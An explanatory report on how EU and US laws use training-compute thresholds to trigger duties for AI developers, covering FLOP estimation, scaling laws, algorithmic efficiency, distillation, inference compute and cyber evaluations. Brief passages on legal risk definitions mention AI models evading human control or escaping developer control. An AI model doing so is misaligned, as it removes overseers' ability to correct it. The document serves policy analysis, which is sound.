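# Training compute as a legal trigger for AI misuse risk: cyberattacks, disinformation, spearphishing and terrorism

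## Compute thresholds in law and what a good proxy must do

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The best-known kind is the large language model behind a chatbot. Developers train one by passing a lot of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, known as the model's training compute. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used training compute to decide which developers must provide extra reports, run extra tests and take extra precautions. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which such a legal duty or presumption applies.

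One aim of these duties is to limit misuse, meaning deliberate harm done with a model's help. Four kinds of misuse recur in the debate. Cyberattacks are break-ins to computer systems or sabotage of them. Disinformation is the deliberate spread of false or misleading claims, often to sway political opinion. Spearphishing is fraud by a message tailored to one person, intended to get a password, money or access. Terrorism includes attacks with chemical or biological weapons and with ordinary explosives. Training compute is a proxy for the risk of such misuse, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure, and it may be a better proxy for some kinds of misuse than for others.

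### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations needed to train a model. They warn against confusing this total with a processor's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed.

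For large language models there is a shortcut that needs only two numbers. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, which makes four more. The approximation suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

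GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

About 1,700 A100 chips running at full speed could do that much arithmetic in a week. Training runs keep chips busy only part of the time, and at half of full speed it would take about 3,300 chips.

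A developer can also calculate this total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission gives the example of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size matters only for models close to a threshold, because the legal thresholds differ by a factor of ten or more.

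Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Of two other models in the guidelines, one has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model is above a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

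Regulators and researchers disagree about which operations to count. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long first pass over text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards. For its systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission counts pre-training, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. Companies further down the chain also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring it.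 Yet they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If so, post-training can change a model's abilities considerably while adding little to the count, even under a rule that includes it.

### The lines now in law

The thresholds in the main legal texts run from 10^23 to 10^26.

| Law | Line | What follows above the line | Status in October 2026 |
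|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: Commission's guide value for general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Duties apply since August 2025; the guide value itself is not binding |
| EU AI Act: Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
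| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government, reports on the security of the model, results of adversarial tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, means of shutdown, yearly outside audit, no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
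| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | Transparency and incident reports; from developers with revenue above $500 million, also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included | Nearly the same duties as SB 53, plus a disclosure statement that large developers file with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

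The lower European threshold determines only whether the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this 10^23 FLOP threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. GPT-3's training compute was about three times this threshold, but it was below the higher European threshold by a factor of 32 and below the American one by a factor of more than 300.

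The higher threshold carries the heavier duties. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise, and a model with such capabilities is classified as a systemic risk. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before a large training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. To contest the presumption, a provider can submit actual or forecast benchmark results, but it bears the burden of proof and must fulfill the duties while the Commission decides. A provider cannot avoid classification by promising safeguards such as blocking dangerous requests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

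The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The order also set a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's legislature adopted the general figure in 2024 in SB 1047, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill added a cost test and a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have taken on the duties of a developer.

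Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to its choice of trigger. He wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

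SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, did little to meet that objection. He had convened an expert working group after the veto, and the bill followed its report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the removal of foundation models below the compute threshold among the concessions that narrowed the bill. (Foundation model is the statute's term for a general-purpose model.) The findings in the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic risks, but leave them to later legislation. Less depends on the threshold in SB 53 than in SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of some models. SB 53 mainly obliges developers to disclose how they assess and manage risk,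 with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's amended RAISE Act is nearly the same as California's law. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the revised version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that both statutes use the same compute and revenue thresholds and require the same frameworks and transparency reports. New York requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and its penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

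### Which kinds of misuse the laws name

A compute threshold determines who has duties. What those duties cover depends on a separate definition of harm, which differs between the European and American texts.

The EU defines systemic risk broadly, covering serious negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives as examples lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. These examples come from Recital 110 in the Act's preamble, which also lists offensive cyber capabilities. Three of the four kinds of misuse therefore appear in the European text, although a recital guides interpretation and does not itself impose duties. Spearphishing is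 not named and would have to qualify as a cyber risk or a threat to public security.

In the United States, the definitions have focused on weapons and cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 defined the models of concern by their potential to help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to enable powerful offensive cyber operations, or to evade human control. SB 1047 kept the same weapons and added cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have covered a model that carried out such an attack and, according to the text in AGORA, a model that gave precise instructions for one.

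SB 53 is narrower on this point. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
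- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- escape from the control of the developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, repeats this definition almost word for word.

Whether the definition covers damage from a cyberattack depends on the phrase about human oversight. It covers an attack that an agent carries out on its own, but on a plain reading it excludes damage of any size if a criminal directed the model step by step, because the criminal was supervising it. For terrorism, the definition covers the four classes of unconventional weapon well but little else. It doesn't cover advice to a person who then builds an ordinary bomb, because that involves neither a listed weapon nor unsupervised conduct by the model.

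The state laws do not cover disinformation. It is not among the listed crimes, and none of the three categories would include a model that helped a campaign to mislead voters. Spearphishing is a closer case because the statutes mention theft by false pretense, and a successful fraudulent email often amounts to that. But the model would have to act without meaningful human oversight, and a single incident would have to cause more than $1 billion in losses. These conditions exclude campaigns run by humans, and probably also those made up of thousands of small frauds. In practice, then, the laws do not require developers to assess either risk, and a developer above 10^26 operations can comply fully with SB 53 without testing how well its model persuades or deceives people.

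### What a good proxy must do

A threshold set on a proxy can miss a dangerous model, which is a false negative, or catch a harmless one, which is a false positive. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold risks catching too much and a high one too little, and that the choice is difficult because there is great uncertainty about how dangerous models are at each level of compute. No threshold can avoid both errors unless every dangerous model took more compute to train than every harmless one. How close this is to being true depends on the harm. A model might be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but be useless for attacking a power grid. A threshold above that model's training compute would wrongly miss it as a spearphishing risk but rightly exclude it as a cyber risk.

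The European Commission gives examples of harmless models that exceed a compute threshold. A model that only transcribes speech, or only raises the resolution of images, may take 10^24 FLOP to train. This is above the guide value of 10^23, but the Commission would not treat the model as general-purpose because it does a single narrow job. Newsom's veto message was about the opposite error, where a threshold misses dangerous models trained with less compute.

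Accuracy is only part of the test, since a very accurate measure that arrives after a model's release would be of little use for prevention. A good proxy should have these properties:

- **Few false negatives and few false positives**, for the particular harm at issue.
- **Known early**, ideally before training starts and at the latest before release.
- **Verifiable** by someone other than the developer.
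- **Hard to game**, so that developers cannot slip under the line while keeping the dangerous ability.
- **Valid over time**, so that the same number continues to mark the same level of danger.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they begin, because they have to reserve chips and budget for the training run in advance. Compute is also fairly easy to verify, because the companies that rent out computing capacity can confirm how much a customer used without learning the details of the model. Heim and Koessler argue that it is hard to game too, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally gets a weaker model if the design and training method stay the same. That argument is weaker if the developer can change the method. California's SB 53 writes some of these properties into law. It directs the Department of Technology to review the definition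 of a frontier model every year, and to favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can check.

Keeping a proxy valid over time is harder, and the laws add to the difficulty because the capabilities they target change as models improve. California's definition is meant to follow models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that this is not a fixed level. But a model that can help an amateur make a weapon can still do so after better models come out. A threshold that rises with the frontier might therefore follow the legal definition perfectly, yet gradually remove oversight from models that are as dangerous as before. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as better training methods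 let developers reach a given ability with less compute, and to raise it if evidence shows that the models above it are mostly harmless or if society's defences get stronger.

How accurate a compute threshold must be depends on what happens to models that cross it. Regulators can use it as a first filter to select models for testing, then set precautions based on the results, or they can treat crossing it as enough to establish that a model is dangerous and what must be done about it. Heim and Koessler defend the first use and reject the second because they consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would allow precautions based on compute alone only if regulators can lift those that prove unnecessary.

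Both the European presumption and the American state laws broadly use compute as a filter. SB 1047 did too, since its ban on release depended on the developer's assessment of risk, and compute only determined who had to make one. False positives in a filter are fairly cheap, because the developer of a harmless model pays for some paperwork and testing, a small expense next to 10^26 operations of training. False negatives are more serious, because a model below the threshold never undergoes the tests that might have shown it to be dangerous. The EU can use its power of designation to cover such models. SB 53 has no equivalent, so models below 10^26 stay outside its requirements, and it merely encourages their developers to report serious incidents.

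## Why training compute predicts capability and what weakens the link

The argument for using training compute as a filter is that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error comes with more ability, and more ability makes a model more useful to someone who intends harm. Researchers have closely measured how compute affects prediction error. They know less about how error relates to ability in general, and least about how it relates to any one dangerous skill.

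### From compute to prediction error

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss measures how far those probabilities were from what actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Developers measure loss on text they have kept out of training, so that memorising the training data doesn't help.

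Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training grows. If a developer divides compute sensibly between parameters and data, the curve has roughly this form:

L(C) ≈ E + k × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. A widely used fit, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, implies a value of about 0.15 for a. With that value, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American one is 10^26, so a model at the American threshold should have about 30% less avoidable loss than one at the EU threshold, if their developers used the same methods and data.

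Because the curve is smooth, a developer can fit it to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for that run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) uses this predictability as the technical basis for its legal argument. A regulator who knows the planned compute can make a similar but rougher forecast before the model exists.

Lower loss also tends to come with broader ability. To predict the next line of a proof or a program, a model has to learn something about mathematics or programming, and no one has to choose those subjects in advance. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of successive models on OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4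 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in written steps. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

Heim and Koessler connect ability to risk in two ways. Many abilities are dual-use, so a model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures can do more harm. Only the dual-use argument bears directly on misuse. Compute also has practical advantages as a measure, since it can be estimated early and verified by outsiders. Heim and Koessler add that it tracks cost, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply and spares small firms and universities.

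### From average error to one dangerous skill

Pistillo and colleagues separate performance, meaning loss, from capability, meaning success at real tasks. Loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, but capability improves unevenly. In their example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, scores jumped well above chance, and they kept rising in larger models. Researchers call such jumps emergence.

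Some critics think that emergence is an artefact of scoring. If a test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. Both sides can be right. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 67%. Gradual improvement on each step has taken the model from mostly failing the task to mostly completing it. Long tasks, such as breaking into a network, should therefore show sharper jumps than short ones, such as writing a message.

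Average loss can also hide a large improvement in a narrow subject. If one in 10,000 tokens of the test text concerns a particular branch of microbiology, and a model's loss on those tokens halves, its overall loss falls by only about 0.005%, assuming those tokens were about as hard to predict as the rest. Developers can also add or remove specialist data, which changes how capable a model is in a dangerous subject but barely changes its training compute. The choice of test text matters too. Pachocki notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on.

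He also acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't claim to know what they will be. This gives regulators a reason to test large models broadly, but no way to work out how much compute a model needs before it becomes useful for, say, making a pathogen.

### Hooker's critique and the defence of a filter

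The best-known critique is Sara Hooker's July 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills emerge at which scale. She judged the existing thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail.

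Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform larger ones. Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, did worse on standard tests than Llama 3 8B, a 2024 Meta model with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Llama took about 7 × 10^23, a fifth as much. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds to keep up with current models and combining them with other measures of risk.

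Heim and Koessler accept that she identifies real difficulties but think she misjudges what thresholds are for. They consider compute the best available measure for a first filter, since better proxies for risk are harder to measure and mostly become available later. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, also defends compute as a filter, on grounds of cost. Without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no danger. Many startups, unlike large companies, could not afford these tests. The alternatives it considers, such as a model's number of users, correlate even less well with performance, and regulators can often measure them only after release.

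This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but a weaker one to Hooker's examples of small models that outperform large ones, because a model that the filter misses goes untested. Transformer defends thresholds only as a way to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, which it expects to happen in the largest models. It doesn't address what to do when smaller models gain the same abilities. How long smaller models take to catch up depends on developments in algorithms, post-training, distillation and inference.

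### Algorithmic efficiency and the decay of a fixed threshold

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers reach the same performance with less compute. They might select better training data, change the model's architecture so that fewer parameters are used for each token, or adjust the training procedure so the model learns more from each pass. As these methods spread, other developers need less compute too. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion, because developers would adopt more efficient methods to save money even if there were no threshold. But both allow developers to stay below a threshold while training models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

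If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a given capability after t years is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

and the time it takes to fall tenfold is ln 10 / ln r. The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
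| 16 times | 0.8 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The lowest rate in the table comes from the most careful work. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain per year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. Pistillo and colleagues use nine months, which puts a tenfold fall at two and a half years. The highest rate comes from an informal analysis that Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted in late 2025 and presented as tentative.

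Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues compared models' loss on standard texts, which mostly captures improvements in pre-training. Scher looked at how much compute later models needed to match earlier models' benchmark scores, which also captures better post-training and anything later developers learned from stronger models. His approach is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it depends on a few models and uncertain estimates of their compute. Developers can also inflate benchmark scores by training towards the benchmark.

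It is hard to believe that the compute needed for a given capability could keep falling 60-fold a year, because after two years a developer could reproduce a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today with less than a tenth of GPT-3's training compute. A threefold yearly fall would still cause trouble for a legal threshold. To keep covering the same capability, California would have to lower its threshold to 10^25 FLOP within about two years, and to 10^24 two years later. Its yearly review could keep pace with that, but at the 60-fold rate the threshold would be off by a factor of 60 by the next review.

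Regulators could try to correct for this with effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. At a threefold gain per year, 10^25 FLOP spent two years after the reference date would count as 9 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. The regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and companies keep their methods secret. Published estimates of the efficiency gain also differ so much that the same model would count as 9 × 10^25 FLOP under one and 3.6 × 10^28 under another.

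### DeepSeek-V3, a strong model below both thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model is a "mixture of experts", which means that it sends each token through only some of its parameters. It has 671 billion parameters in all, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do arithmetic, so its training compute was about

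C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a thirtieth of the US threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it built from V3 by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later reported that this extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2.8 million for V3, so it adds little to the total. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on Meta's published figures of 405 billion parameters, all active, and 15.6 trillion tokens. That is well above the EU threshold and more than 11 times V3's total. In DeepSeek's own tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama scored 51%, V3 59% and R1 about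 72%.

A company ran those tests on its own product, and a science quiz does not measure how much a model would help with an attack. But the gap in scores is too large for flattering test conditions alone to explain. The presumption in Article 51 would have required a systemic-risk evaluation for Llama but not for R1, although R1 was clearly stronger at the kind of reasoning such an evaluation examines. The European Commission could have made R1 subject to the same evaluation by designating it individually.

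### Post-training and the loss figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

R1's advantage over V3 came from post-training. A pre-trained model can imitate many kinds of text, including good and bad solutions to the same problem. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt a problem many times, score the attempts automatically or with human judges, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. This makes the model better at solving problems but not noticeably better at predicting ordinary text, so its loss hardly changes.

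The clearest figures on this come from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, led the 2020 study that did most to establish scaling laws for language models. After Pachocki proposed in his post that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's loss figures and compared them with ability, measured on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the original index, which uses a statistical model to give each AI system a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, much as chess ratings do for players and puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), report the numbers.

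| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so loss figures are comparable only within each company. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in their public ones. Neither problem affects the main pattern. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored much lower than o3, so a limit based on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum.

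A model can reach the same loss through a large training run with ordinary methods or a smaller one with better methods. Kaplan's table contains no compute figures for these models, so his data test only the part of the argument that leads from loss to ability. They also bear on how regulators count compute. If GPT-4o, o1 and o3 began from similar pre-trained models, as their nearly equal losses suggest, a threshold that counted only pre-training compute would treat all three alike. Heim and Koessler preferred such a count in 2024, when fine-tuning added at most about 14% to the compute of the large models they knew of. The EU and California also count post-training compute, which now looks like the better choice. But R1 shows that a large gain can come from a small addition to the total, so the wider count solves only part of the problem.

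According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse measure of a model's ability than loss, and Anthropic disclosed at the same time that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. He also warns that limiting only pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. A compute threshold that counted only pre-training would create the same incentive.

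The relationship between loss and ability also changes over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so most of the progress must have come from post-training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that ability scores have not accelerated nearly as much.

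A weak base model limits what post-training can achieve. The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh explains in *The sample efficiency black hole* that reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, because otherwise there is no success to reward. He also describes the process as narrow, since each skill needs its own practice tasks and often hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. This matters for misuse because a developer can raise one skill far above what the model's compute would suggest and leave the others unchanged.

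### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a smaller one to reproduce them. The answers contain successful reasoning that the strong model learned through trial and error, so the smaller one can learn it without repeating that process. When DeepSeek released R1, it fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. By DeepSeek's measurements, one with 7 billion parameters then solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

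When the European Commission counts the compute of a model derived from a larger one, it leaves out the parent model's compute, so the count misses most of what the derived model has gained. This is sensible as accounting, since a single large run would otherwise put every descendant in the systemic-risk category, including very weak ones. But it also lets a model acquire abilities that took 10^26 FLOP to create and still have a compute total far below 10^25 FLOP.

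Dwarkesh thinks laggards catch up so fast because most progress comes from better data, which they can extract from a public model by querying it (distillation). They cannot copy training tricks that way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not benefit from American work. Besides distillation, that benefit includes efficiency methods that American companies have already proved, purchases of the same training tasks, and stolen secrets.

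But distillation requires a stronger model to copy. If that model's training compute crossed the threshold and its developer tested it properly, regulators would know about the dangerous ability before the copies appeared. Pistillo and colleagues see this interval as a chance to prepare defences. ChinaTalk estimates that it may last only about half a year, and regulators cannot recall a distilled model once someone publishes its parameters.

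### Inference compute

A model also uses compute each time it answers. At two operations per active parameter, a model the size of R1 uses roughly 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10^13. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the compute rises about fortyfold. Running it 100 times that way and keeping the best result takes about 4,000 times as much compute as the direct answer. This extra compute can greatly raise success rates on problems that benefit from careful work, but it does not change the training compute on which the law depends.

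OpenAI lists step-by-step reasoning among the limits of its own measure, because such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would produce advanced abilities, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

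The philosopher Toby Ord developed the argument in his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which distinguishes two ways of using the extra compute. If companies use it when customers run the model, he argues, training thresholds stop working, because the same trained model is weak or strong depending on how much its user pays. Access to a model's parameters also becomes less valuable, since anyone who downloads or steals them must still buy the computing power to run them well. Companies may instead use inference compute inside the laboratory, having a model think at length about problems and then training the next version on the results. The effects of this are harder to foresee, and could range from a revival of pre-training to a cycle in which each model helps produce a better one.

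In one of the two cases Ord distinguishes, what an attacker can do with a model depends on budget. A state or a well-funded criminal group could get far more out of a model below the threshold than an individual could with the same download. In the other case, a developer's compute total should rise under the EU's rules, because the Commission counts compute spent on generating private synthetic data. Transformer suggests that legislators could explicitly count reinforcement learning and inference compute, or extend the rules to any model with abilities similar to those above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047 did. The second option, though Transformer calls it a fudge, would also require someone to measure the abilities of models that the threshold had excluded.

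### Comparing models of the same period

Many of the examples against compute compare models from different years or models with very different post-training. If both are held constant, compute does much better. Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on about the same 15 trillion tokens and released them together. Its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, follow their training compute:

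| Model | Approximate training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 89% |

Scaling laws predict this order. The EU threshold falls between the two larger models. They differ by only three points, partly because the test leaves little room for improvement near the top. Anthropic's 2026 models show a similar order at a much higher level. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic applied the same post-training to four progressively larger and stronger base models. The two largest, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, had losses of 0.243 and 0.237 and scored 177.4 and 179.4 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic did not give their training compute, so this is evidence about scale in general and only indirectly about FLOP.

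Transformer argued in 2024 that leading models arrive in waves, with similar compute and similar abilities, and that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Within a wave, most leading models differ in compute by less than a factor of ten, and differences in data and post-training can easily outweigh that gap, as with GPT-4.5 and o3. Compute is therefore a poor way to rank the few dozen models near the top, which limits how much a threshold can do. Gaps of a hundred or a thousand times are harder to close. A single year's improvements in method would be unlikely to bring a model trained with 10^22 FLOP up to the level of that year's best models, unless its developer could distil from one of them. Compute can therefore be used to rule out most of the thousands of small models that researchers and companies train in a given year.

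## Cyberattacks: simulated network intrusions and the spread of the skill

Evaluators can measure a model's skill at cyberattacks fairly directly by giving it a simulated network to break into and recording how far it gets. Several generations of models have attacked the same network, so the results show roughly when a model first reached a new level of skill and how soon other developers' models matched it. Comparing those results with training compute is harder because the companies with the strongest models publish little about how much they use.

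### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are short "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. But each challenge tests one skill, while a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence across many machines.

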